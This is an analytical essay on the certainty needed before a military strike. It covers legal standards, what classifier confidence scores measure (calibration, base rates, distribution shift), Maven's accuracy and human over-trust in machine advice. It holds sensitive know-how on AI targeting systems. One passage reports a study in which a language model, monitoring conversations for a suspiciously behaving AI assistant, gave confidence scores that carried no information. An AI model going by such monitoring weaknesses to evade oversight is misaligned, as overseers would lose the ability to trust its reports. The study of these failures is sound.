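The 2023 text appears to still be in force. Savage's *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* quoted the manual's verification rule as current during the first weeks of the 2026 war. The Joint Chiefs last updated the standing rules of engagement in 2005, according to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*, and *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* still treated them as the basic reference in March 2026.

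Policy has changed more. On 30 January 2025 President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's 2022 rules for strikes on terrorist suspects and restored those from his first term. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) records the change but does not state how much certainty the restored rules require. American officials told CBS News (*Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*) that the change gave commanders more freedom and widened the range of people they could target. The "near certainty" standard of 2013 may therefore no longer apply.

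The rules for the war with Iran are harder to judge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 2 March 2026 that American forces were fighting with "no stupid rules of engagement", but that does not show whether soldiers still needed reasonable certainty. Changing those rules could not lower the minimum set by law. A standard can also weaken without a change in wording if fewer people are there to apply it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticised Hegseth for replacing the services' top lawyers and abolishing teams whose job was to limit civilian harm.

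The Pentagon also revised its joint targeting doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but the 2018 edition is the latest that the public can read, Bloomberg News reported in June in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new edition describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, although the Pentagon says a human remains in the loop for critical decisions. If a system is to initiate actions by itself, someone has to set in advance how certain it must be.

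### The same 90% for a tank and for a man in a house

Schmitt and Schauss think it is a mistake to look for one answer to that question. In their view, the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty the law tolerates. They express this as an inequality, which an attack must satisfy to be lawful:

*value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it*

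They calculate the probability on the left by multiplying the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the weapon works, and a factor for how far the death or damage would produce the desired effect. The probability on the right is the chance that the identification is wrong multiplied by the chance that the weapon works. They warn against applying the formula mechanically because nobody can measure these values exactly. Invented figures still help to show how the argument works.

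Suppose a drone crew are 90% sure that an object in the desert is an enemy tank advancing on friendly troops. If they are wrong, they will kill the civilian driver of an excavator. Another crew are 90% sure that a man alone in a house is a junior fighter, whom his group could replace within a day. If they are wrong, they will kill a civilian and destroy his home. For simplicity, assume that the weapons always work and that hitting a real target always has the desired effect.

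| | Tank in a desert | Man in a house |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the attack if the identification is right | 20 | 1 |
| Harm if it is wrong | 10 | 12 |
| Expected value at 90% | 18 | 0.9 |
| Expected harm at 90% | 1 | 1.2 |
| Certainty at which the two are equal | 33% | 92% |

At 90%, the attack on the tank passes easily and the attack on the man fails. Most of the difference comes from the value of the target, since the harm from a mistake is nearly the same in both cases.

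The idea that the required certainty depends on the situation has wide support. The ICRC wrote in 2009 that it must reflect what an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a wrong decision would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. Under Norway's military manual, an attacker weighs doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The ICRC's factors do not include the value of the target as such, but the 2023 American manual includes the military advantage expected from the attack, which brings it closer to Schmitt and Schauss's position.

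On the table's figures, the inequality would permit an attack on an object with a 33% chance of being a tank, even though it is twice as likely to be an excavator. Schmitt and Schauss don't offer the inequality as a rule for making decisions, and they accept that speculation is never enough. But they believe that disrupting enemy command at a critical moment may justify an attack despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification".

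Some defend weighing a target's value against the risk of mistaken identity by analogy with proportionality, the rule that compares military advantage with incidental harm to civilians. The analogy is imperfect, because proportionality concerns people near a lawful target, while in a case of mistaken identity the civilian is the person being aimed at. The Galić judges refused to read an exception for military necessity into the ban on attacking civilians. Letting a valuable target excuse a high chance of attacking a civilian comes close to creating such an exception.

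Schmitt and Schauss discuss proposals by two other scholars who also let the standard vary. One, Geoffrey Corn, borrows levels of proof from American law on police searches. He would require only reasonable suspicion to attack enemy soldiers or military equipment, probable cause for objects that normally have civilian uses, and a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) for civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. For unconventional targets far from active fighting, he would require something like clear and convincing proof.

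Adil Haque sets a firmer minimum. The evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is protected, and must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises as the target's military value falls, so attacking an armed group's clerk might require near certainty. Haque argues that killing an innocent person is morally worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill. Schmitt and Schauss object that he brings non-legal ideas into the law. They may be right, but his minimum, unlike their formula, would rule out attacking the probable excavator.

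The two cases also differ in how much time the attacker has. The tank may open fire within a minute, but the man may be asleep, and a drone could watch his house for another day. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol tells attackers to call for more information even when there is only slight doubt. If another day of watching is feasible and could show who he is, the crew have to keep watching, even if 90% would have been enough with no time to wait.

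### The case for and against fixing a number

Phrases such as "reasonable certainty" hide disagreement. One officer may use the phrase when she thinks an identification is 70% likely to be right, and another only at 95%. American intelligence agencies have had the same problem, so they assign percentages to such terms, with "likely" starting at 55%. A commander who didn't know that might think "likely" supports an attack much more strongly than the analyst intended.

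A numerical legal threshold of the kind Vestner expects armed forces to adopt would make such differences visible and the standard easier to test and audit. If a commander lowered the threshold during a busy week, there would be a record of the change, which there isn't when an officer quietly becomes less demanding.

The most serious objection to a numerical threshold is that it would permit a known share of wrongful attacks. If a force sets the threshold at 95% and attacks 2,000 targets that only just reach it, it can expect about 100 of those attacks to be on civilians or civilian objects, if the scores are accurate. Supporters can reply that unwritten standards also lead to wrongful attacks, which nobody counts. That is a good reply if the aim is to reduce the total number of wrongful attacks, because a force can't easily reduce errors it doesn't measure.

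A numerical threshold does not fully settle who is responsible for mistaken strikes. In the Galić case, the judges accepted that attacking civilians "wilfully" can include acting recklessly, meaning that the attacker was not certain of the result but accepted that it might happen. A commander who signs an order allowing one error in 20 has accepted a similar risk in writing. A prosecution over a single strike would probably still fail, because a person can reasonably believe something that is 95% likely. It would have a better chance if the commander had lowered the threshold knowing that most of the added targets were civilian.

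A probability also leaves out how much evidence there is and where it came from. An analyst might reach 90% after watching a house for three weeks, or from one informant who has been right nine times out of ten. A single new fact could overturn the estimate far more easily in the second case. This is why Haque asks how reliable the evidence is as well as which way it points. American intelligence analysts similarly distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in that judgement. Under a law that set only a required probability, the two cases would count the same.

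A single number would also be too strict for the tank or too lax for the man in the house. Lawmakers could set a separate number for each kind of target, along the lines of Corn's levels, but the analyst would then have to know the kind of target before she knew which number applied. If she is unsure whether a building is a command post or a home, choosing the category already answers much of that question.

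These objections are stronger against using a number to permit attacks than against using one only to forbid them. A force could prohibit any attack below a tested minimum and still require every feasible check above it. That would keep most of the benefits for testing and audit, but tired officers might come to treat the minimum as sufficient. The law does not require such a figure, but a state could adopt one as policy, much as the White House adopted "near certainty".

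### Reasonable mistakes and failures to verify

Whatever the standard, some attacks that meet it will kill civilians. Suppose two officers each order a strike on a green army truck, and both trucks turn out to have been sold to grain merchants. The first officer checked with the unit that had followed the truck, then read the latest reports, none of which mentioned a sale. The second had a report of the sale in her file but didn't open it, because the classifier's score was 97%. Both officers honestly believed they were attacking a military objective.

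The first officer made a reasonable mistake. The law judges her on the information she had or could reasonably have obtained, so she has probably broken no rule. The second failed to verify her target. She would have failed even if the truck she struck had been full of shells, because the duty concerns what an attacker does before the strike. There is also a practical reason to treat them differently, since excusing the second officer would reward others for leaving files unopened, while punishing the first would not teach anyone to check more carefully, because she had missed no reasonable check.

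A failure to verify is not always a war crime. The Galić judges excluded mere negligence from the crime of attacking civilians, and required prosecutors to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. If the second officer forgot to check the file, her state may have violated the law of war without her being guilty of that crime. If she suspected what was in it and chose not to look, she would be much closer to recklessness.

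Much therefore depends on which information counts. Britain's declaration refers to information "reasonably available", which would cover an unopened report in the officer's own file. Boothby noted that the American manual still omits "reasonably" when it discusses available information. Two members of Congress also objected that the manual requires "feasible precautions", while the Protocol requires everything feasible.

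Boothby also criticized the manual's treatment of cognitive bias, the habits of thought that lead people to see what they expect. The department's lawyers treat training against such bias as an optional measure that policymakers may add. Boothby argued that if a force knows that bias causes misidentification and that training reduces it, the duty to take feasible precautions already requires the training. The same reasoning would apply to a force that knows its classifier often mistakes farm vehicles for army trucks at dusk and has an easy way to check.

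An officer's mistake can also be reasonable only because someone else was careless. If the staff who maintain the target database had received the report of the sale but never entered it, the officer on duty could have made every check available to her and still attacked the merchant. She would have a good defence, but the people responsible for the database and the commanders who relied on it without having anyone review it might not.

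## What a classifier's confidence score measures

A classifier's confidence score measures only how well an image fits one category compared with the others on a fixed list. The officer who left a report unopened because of a 97% score mistakenly treated that number as the chance that the truck was a lawful target. Only testing can show whether the score is also the probability that the label is right, and the test result holds only while the vehicles and conditions resemble those in the test.

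### From raw numbers to a percentage

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer produces one raw number for each category. These numbers can be of any size, positive or negative, and a higher one means that the image fits that category better. A formula called softmax then turns them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If there are n categories with raw numbers z₁ to zₙ, the score for category k is:

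*exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]*

Here exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The system reports the category with the highest score and gives that score as its confidence. The table shows the result for two images, using invented raw numbers and only three categories.

| Category | First image: raw number | First image: score | Second image: raw number | Second image: score |
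|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army truck | 5 | 93.6% | −5 | 93.6% |
| Civilian truck | 2 | 4.7% | −8 | 4.7% |
| Missile launcher | 1 | 1.7% | −9 | 1.7% |

The second image fits every category much worse than the first, but its scores are identical. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers, and those are the same in both columns. An operator who sees "army truck, 93.6%" therefore can't tell whether the object looks very much like an army truck or looks little like one but even less like anything else on the list.

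The exponential function also makes the score climb quickly. If the raw number for "army truck" in the first image rose from 5 to 7, the score would go from 93.6% to 99.1%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) blames this fast growth for many of the high scores that classifiers give to wrong answers.

### Objects that are not on the list

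Suppose the camera picks up a combine harvester. The classifier has no category for harvesters, but the three scores must still add up to 100%, so it will label the harvester a truck or a launcher. Softmax treats every input as a member of one of the listed categories, which *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls the closed-world assumption.

The score for the harvester may be low if it looks about equally unlike all three, but it can also be very high. In an example from *GIM* (2020), a network that had learned to separate three groups of points received points from a fourth group and assigned them to the third with high confidence. The network had learned the boundaries between the groups but not what each group looked like, so any point far enough on one side of a boundary got a high score, even if it resembled nothing in the training data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*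 (2021) makes the more general point that a softmax layer can learn to give middling scores where two categories overlap, but does not by itself become less confident as inputs get further from the training data.

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network to read handwritten digits and then fed it random noise. The network classified the noise as digits with an average confidence score of 91%.

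In the same experiments, however, unfamiliar images tended to score lower than familiar ones. A randomly chosen image of a real digit would score higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. A score can therefore help to spot unfamiliar objects if the user knows how high ordinary objects usually score. The user needs that comparison because a score of 91%, which looks high, was low for this network.

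Developers can add an "other" category and train it on harvesters, buses and cranes. That should help with those objects, but a war zone will contain others that nobody thought to photograph. Even a type of object in the training data can be unfamiliar from a particular angle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this with radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. For 30 types, the training images included the steep downward angle used in the test. For the other ten, the nearest training images were 45 degrees away. The network correctly labelled only 9% of the test images of those ten types and labelled almost 90% as one of the other 30.

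When none of the 40 types had training images at the test angle, the network got 22% right. Adding images at that angle for most types made it less accurate on the rest, probably because it had learned to treat the look of the steep angle as a sign of the types it had seen that way. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident but reports only the labels, not the scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high threshold would have removed them.

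### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration, the match between scores and results, has a simple formal definition. The chance (P) that a label with score p is right must equal p:

*P(label is right | score = p) = p*

Few answers will have exactly the same score, so testers group answers into bands of similar scores and compare the average score in each band with the share of right answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and gives more weight to bands with more answers:

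*ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |share rightₘ − average scoreₘ|*

In this formula, nₘ is the number of answers in band m and N is the total. Here is an invented test with 1,000 answers in three bands.

| Average score in the band | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 430 | 86% | 9 points |

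The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 9, or 8.5 percentage points. For targeting, the average matters less than the band above the threshold. If this system proposes only targets from the top band, users will expect 25 of its 500 proposals to be wrong, but 70 will be. A system with a much lower ECE could have the same fault in its top band if its scores in the lower bands were accurate, so a single published calibration figure is not enough to judge a threshold.

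Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that many networks of that time were overconfident. A 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5 points, compared with 4.9 for a much older and less accurate five-layer design. One likely reason is that a network that already labels nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training result by pushing the scores for those labels closer to 100%. Newer families of networks may be better or worse calibrated, so these results don't show whether a particular targeting system is overconfident, but they are a reason to test it.

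Guo and colleagues also found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, often works. Developers divide all the raw numbers by the same value, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the raw numbers for the first image become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and its scores become 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%. Developers choose the temperature that best fits labelled examples kept out of training. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3.

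The label stays the same, because dividing every raw number by 2 leaves the largest one largest. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling doesn't affect accuracy. But it can change which targets an operator sees. At a threshold of 90%, the army truck would appear on the screen before the correction but not after it, even though the picture was the same. A commander therefore has to choose the threshold again whenever engineers recalibrate the system.

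The correction also assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the examples used to choose the temperature come from the same mix of images as those the system will later see. It can only match scores to the answer key, which may still list "army truck" as the right answer for the grain merchant's truck.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Calibration alone does not make a score useful. Suppose one vehicle in five on a road is a military objective, and a program gives every vehicle a score of 20%. The program is perfectly calibrated, since 20% of the vehicles it scored at 20% are military objectives, but its scores can't help anyone decide which vehicle to look at.

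A useful score must also be higher when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Researchers measure this with a statistic called AUROC. For confidence scores, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score would have an AUROC of 100%, and one that carried no information would have 50%.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a case in which this ability disappeared. They were studying whether people and an AI model do better together than apart, which depends on knowing when the model is likely to be wrong. GPT-5-mini, a language model (a program that generates text) from OpenAI, answered each question 20 times and output a confidence level with each answer. On 191 mixed questions, its confidence had an AUROC of about 80%, which made it a fairly good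 guide to whether the answers were right.

The researchers also gave the model 306 conversations and asked whether an AI assistant in them was behaving suspiciously. It judged about 77% of them correctly, but the AUROC of its confidence was about 51%. Recalibration can't fix this. Another measure, based on how often the model's repeated answers agreed, was available for only about 30 of the conversations. Recalibrating it reduced the ECE from about 25 points to 5 but left the AUROC at 51%. The corrected scores roughly matched the model's accuracy on average but still didn't indicate which answers were more likely to be wrong.

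The deception tests resemble targeting in one way, since fighters also try to look harmless. But reading transcripts is very different from recognising vehicles, and these results come from one fairly small model, so they don't show that scores for military targets are uninformative. They do show that a score can be informative on one task and uninformative on another, which is a good reason to measure AUROC on the actual task.

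### Confidence that a language model states in words

Language models are now part of targeting software, so officers may see this kind of confidence too. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the Pentagon's main targeting platform uses them to answer analysts' questions and look for patterns in what other programs have detected. An analyst could ask such a model whether a depot is still active and get the reply "probably, 85% confident".

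The model generates that 85% as text, like the rest of its reply, rather than by applying softmax to a list containing "active" and "inactive". Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a self-published handbook, calls such stated figures notoriously unreliable. One alternative is to run the same question many times and count the answers. Roitman calculates that, in the worst case, it takes 97 runs to estimate the model's rate of "yes" answers to within 10 percentage points, and 9,604 to get within one point. Even then, that rate may be far from the chance that the depot is active.

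Xu and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence with the share of its 20 answers that agreed. Before any correction, both had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 18 points. After recalibration on a separate set of questions, the error fell to about 5 points for stated confidence and 6.5 for agreement. For this model, at least, stated confidence was as good a starting point as agreement, which takes more work to measure.

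But the correction needs hundreds of questions with known answers, similar to those that people will later ask. Confidence matched results reasonably well on questions that a web search could answer, but poorly on very hard academic ones. None of the questions involved intelligence reports. Unless someone has tested a model on questions like the one about the depot, its "85%" is best read like "very likely" from an adviser whose record nobody has checked.

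### When real targets are rare

Even a well-tested classifier can produce mostly false alarms if few of the vehicles it examines are targets. Suppose that a classifier flags 95% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. Before buying it, the armed forces test it on 10,000 images, half of which show launchers. At those rates, it flags 4,750 launchers and 100 other vehicles, so about 98% of its flags are correct. They then use it in an area where 100 of the 10,000 vehicles passing through are launchers. At the same rates, it flags 95 launchers and 198 other vehicles, so about two-thirds of its flags are false alarms.

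| | In the area | In the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 5,000 |
| Other vehicles | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Launchers flagged (95%) | 95 | 4,750 |
| Other vehicles flagged (2%) | 198 | 100 |
| All flags | 293 | 4,850 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 98% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns. But in the area there are 99 other vehicles for every launcher, so even a small error rate produces twice as many false flags as true ones. An officer who remembers the test result will think a flagged vehicle is almost certainly a launcher, when it probably isn't.

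The general formula uses the share of real targets (b), the share of them that the system flags (s) and the share of other objects that it wrongly flags (f):

*share of flags that are right = s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]*

The classifier flags 95% of launchers and 2% of other vehicles, so a launcher is 47.5 times as likely to be flagged. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 47.5, whatever they were before. In the test set the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 47.5 to 1, but in the area they start at 1 to 99 and rise only to about 1 to 2.

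The problem is not visible in overall accuracy. The classifier labels 98.0% of the vehicles in the area correctly, which is better than its 96.5% on the test set. A program that never flagged anything would label 99% of them correctly. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against using plain accuracy when one kind of object is far more common than the other.

The same problem affects confidence scores. Suppose engineers have calibrated the scores on the test set, and the system gives a vehicle a score of 98%. Among the vehicles in the area, the same evidence supports only about a 33% probability that the vehicle is a launcher. Engineers can adjust for this if they know how common launchers are, but in a war nobody has counted the launchers, and the enemy is trying to hide them. If there were 10 in the area instead of 100, fewer than one flag in 20 would be right.

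A flag is more likely to be right if the classifier makes fewer false flags or if launchers make up a larger share of the vehicles it examines. For 95% of the flags to be right in the area with 100 launchers, the number of false ones would have to fall from 198 to 5, which means wrongly flagging 0.05% of the other vehicles instead of 2%. If radio intercepts lead analysts to a compound where half of the vehicles are launchers, the existing classifier's flags there are right 98% of the time. Most of that certainty comes from the intercepts, since without them the same flag would be right 32% of the time.

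A human observer with the same error rates would also make 198 mistakes if he could look at 10,000 vehicles, so the arithmetic is not a reason to prefer people. But it matters more for software, because software makes it practical to search whole regions where almost nothing is a target.

### What 98% for "launcher" leaves open

Suppose the classifier is searching the compound, so that 98% is the true probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher. This is a favourable case for relying on a score, because a launcher is military by its nature. But the attackers still need to know whether it is in the enemy's military use now. It might be a burnt-out wreck, in which case destroying it would bring no military advantage. The attackers' allies might have captured it an hour ago, or its crew might be standing beside it, surrendering.

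If one launcher in ten at the compound is a wreck or in friendly hands, the chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher in enemy use is 98% × 90%, or about 88%. The 90% comes from battle reports, the positions of friendly units and recent observation of the site, not from the classifier, and no test on labelled images could have measured it. A sharper camera might reveal scorch marks on a wreck, but it won't show who holds a launcher that changed hands undamaged.

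For the truck, the second number matters much more. Suppose the army has sold a third of its trucks of this model to civilians. A calibrated 93.6% for "army truck" then means about a 62% chance that the army still has it, before considering what it is carrying. A classifier that never misidentified the truck's model would raise this only to 67%.

Officers could reasonably multiply the two numbers and act on the result, as a supporter of tested scores might still propose. But the result would no longer be a classifier's confidence score, and its reliability would depend largely on a figure someone estimated from other intelligence.

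### New ground, bad weather and camouflage

Every figure so far assumes that the classifier works as well in the field as in its tests, but Shaya's experiments show that accuracy can drop sharply in new surroundings. He trained a network on radar images of the 40 vehicle types parked on two kinds of open ground, then tested it on the same types in a factory area, a city and a wood. The network correctly classified 96.8% of new images from the training sites, but only 22.8% of images from the new sites.

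Part of the explanation is that the network had learned to recognize the ground as well as the vehicles. In an older set of radar images of ten military vehicles, Shaya blanked out the middle of each picture, where the vehicle was, leaving only a thin frame of terrain. A network trained on these frames still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing, presumably because the terrain differed slightly from one vehicle to the next. Relying on terrain in this way improves accuracy on test pictures from the same collection but doesn't work at a new location.

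Shortcuts were only part of the problem. When Shaya removed the background from the images of the 40 types and trained the network on the vehicles alone, it still got only 30.8% right at the new sites. The task was also hard, because the network had to tell 40 models apart. A system that only had to distinguish trucks from tanks would probably lose less accuracy. Researchers treat the problem as central. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists new kinds of target and unfamiliar imaging conditions among the things a radar recognition system must handle.

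The damage is greatest when accuracy falls but confidence scores do not. According to Military Times, a US Air Force general described such a case in 2021, in which an experimental targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. A confidence threshold below 90% would not have screened out those errors. The general blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The reported remark doesn't include how many images were involved or what the program was meant to detect, so it can't show how common such failures are.

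In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson explains that in early 2022 the American military's recognition software was not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. Staff collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find targets. Retraining can evidently work quickly, but it requires examples from the new conditions, so a model is likely to be at its worst in the first days of a war in a new place.

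Camouflage is harder to train for because the enemy keeps changing it. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are all camouflaged. Missed targets are mainly a problem for the attacker, but disguise can also endanger civilians. If an army hides its launchers under the tarpaulins that farmers use, engineers who retrain a classifier to find those launchers may also cause it to flag farm trailers.

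Old data cause a different kind of error. A score calculated this morning from a three-week-old photograph applies to the site as it was three weeks ago. A program that took a site's function from an outdated record, such as the American record for the school in Minab, could have been perfectly calibrated for the year the record was written.

### Two scores from one source

A second classifier should help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose it has the same error rates and examines the 293 vehicles flagged in the area. It will confirm about 90 of the 95 launchers and only 4 of the 198 other vehicles, so 96% of the vehicles that both classifiers flag will be launchers.

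If the two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, most of that benefit disappears. If the second repeats half of the first one's false flags, both will flag 90 launchers and 99 other vehicles, so fewer than half of the vehicles flagged by both will be launchers. If it repeats every decision of the first, the share that are launchers stays at 32%. In all three cases, the screen shows two programs agreeing, each with a high score.

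Classifiers can share mistakes even when different people have built them in different ways. Shaya compared a network first trained on ordinary photographs with one first trained on about 180,000 radar images. Given only the background, they picked the correct type out of 40 for 63% and 68% of images, and both did badly at the new sites. He did not count how often they gave the same wrong answer to the same image. Still, two networks that rely on the terrain will tend to be wrong in the same places, so their agreement deserves less weight than the multiplication above gives it.

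The same thing happens with human reports. An informant says that a warehouse holds rockets. An analyst enters this in a database, a program raises the building's rating because of the entry, and a language model summarises the database for a commander. The commander may count an informant, an analyst and two programs, but only the informant knew anything about the warehouse. According to CSIS, the Maven platform at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and on considerably more since. Many of these must be independent, since a radio intercept and a satellite photograph rarely go wrong for the same reason, but a commander can't tell which ones are from the count alone.

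To combine two scores properly, analysts need to know how often both systems are wrong about the same object. Testers can measure this by running both systems on the same labelled images. If nobody has done so, it is safer to trace each score back to the sensor or person it came from, and to count two scores from the same source as one.

### Published accuracy figures for Maven

Maven is the best-known American program for recognising objects in military imagery. The most widely quoted figures for its accuracy are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times summarises them as about 60% accuracy in identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. According to an article on Nordot, the figures are for identifying a tank, and the lowest is for snow. If so, they are weak evidence of how accurately Maven identifies trucks,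 buildings or people.

Two accounts of Maven's first years could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm could recognise people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy after a week of combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on the project, says that more than half of the early detections were wrong. The imaginary launcher classifier has a similar pair of results, because it labels 98% of vehicles correctly even though two thirds of its detections are wrong. Neither account explains exactly what the testers counted, so we can't tell whether the figures measure different things or one source is mistaken.

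The 2024 figures are similarly incomplete. An accuracy of 60% on tanks may mean that the software found 60 of every 100 tanks and missed the rest, or that 60 of every 100 objects it labelled as tanks were tanks and the rest were something else. The summaries also omit confidence scores, so readers cannot tell from them how often a detection scored at 90% was right.

These figures are now out of date. CSIS reports that by all accounts the platform's performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives no accuracy figure for the recognition models. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, says on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the software tells objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", but it also gives no number that an outsider could check. According to MeriTalk,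 the agency has set up an accreditation scheme to judge how accurate and reliable such models are. The scheme's results would be more useful than another overall percentage if they included the share of detections that were right in each region and season, and how that share changed with the confidence score.

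## Whether human review catches a wrong identification

Maven's published accuracy figures don't show how many of its detections are wrong, so a civilian whom the software wrongly flags depends largely on a person noticing the mistake. Human checks, which the Israeli and American militaries both cite when critics question their software, can fail. In experiments, people judging simulated targets often gave up correct answers because a machine gave a different one, and in the missile strike on the school in Minab, a wrong label passed every human check.

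### Experiments with a robot adviser

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put volunteers in roughly the position of a drone operator. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of what drone strikes do to civilians. The volunteers then briefly saw a series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which it contained and how sure they were. After a robot gave its own answer, they could change theirs, and they then decided whether to fire a missile.

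The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with the volunteers, they reversed their answers in 58% of cases in a laboratory experiment and 67% in a second experiment online. Their confidence also rose when the robot agreed and fell when it disagreed.

This habit can make a person less accurate. Suppose someone working alone is right 70 times out of 100, and an adviser challenges half of her answers at random. If she gives way two times in three, she abandons about 23 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones, so she ends up right only about 57 times.

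The volunteers were not soldiers, and the task tested their memory of an image they had barely seen. They also didn't know that the robot was guessing, so they had some reason to accept its opinion when they remembered the image poorly. An analyst with a file, a telephone and an hour to spare is in a much better position to disagree with a machine than they were, but one who spends 20 seconds on a target, as an Israeli officer described doing with Lavender, is closer to their position.

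Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested a larger and more varied group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the AI system. Those who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, and this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants' answers also depended on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. The experiment tested members of the public, but if officers respond in the same way, a short, enthusiastic briefing on new software could be worse for their judgement than no briefing.

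Evidence about trained soldiers comes mostly from accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Patriot system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. These crews had only seconds to decide. Their mistakes show that training does not prevent people from accepting a wrong identification, and may even encourage it, but two incidents are too few to estimate how often this happens.

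### How a displayed score affects the reviewer

The robot in Holbrook's experiments gave an opinion, but targeting software may also display a confidence score. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence an AI system displayed. The effect could persist after the system stopped giving advice. It was weaker when people learned immediately whether each decision was right.

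Targeting rarely provides that kind of feedback. An analyst may never learn whether the man in the house was a fighter, and if nobody investigates, he will remain listed as one in the file. The result is also a problem for commanders who treat a reviewer's confidence as a second opinion. If an analyst sees a score of 97% and then reports that she is 95% sure, part of her certainty may have come from the score.

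In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that a confidence score can help people decide when to trust a model, but it did not make the decisions people and the model made together more accurate. They suggested that people also need knowledge the model lacks, so that they can correct its mistakes. This supports the view that a reviewer is most useful when she has evidence from another source, such as the report of a truck's sale.

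*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which shares some authors with the 2025 experiment, found that people had difficulty noticing when a model's confidence scores were too high or too low, and that these badly calibrated scores made their decisions worse. Telling users about the poor calibration lowered their trust but did not improve their decisions, because they then ignored good advice too. None of these three studies involved military targets or professional analysts, but they are still a reason to test a targeting system together with its users, because officers may misjudge when to rely on a score even if it is well calibrated.

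### What people got wrong in Kabul

People also misidentify targets without a classifier. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, American forces were looking for a second attacker. They followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers they mistook for explosives held water. They fired a Hellfire missile that killed him and nine others, all civilians, seven of them children.

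The Pentagon first defended the strike but accepted responsibility within a month, as the Associated Press notes in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The air force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. The video showed a child near the target two minutes before the missile launch.

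The watchers had good video and much more than 20 seconds. But as the hours passed, they mostly saw the man do things that either a bomber or an aid worker might do, such as visit an office or load containers, and they took this as further support for what they already believed. They needed a fact that would distinguish between the two, such as who employed him.

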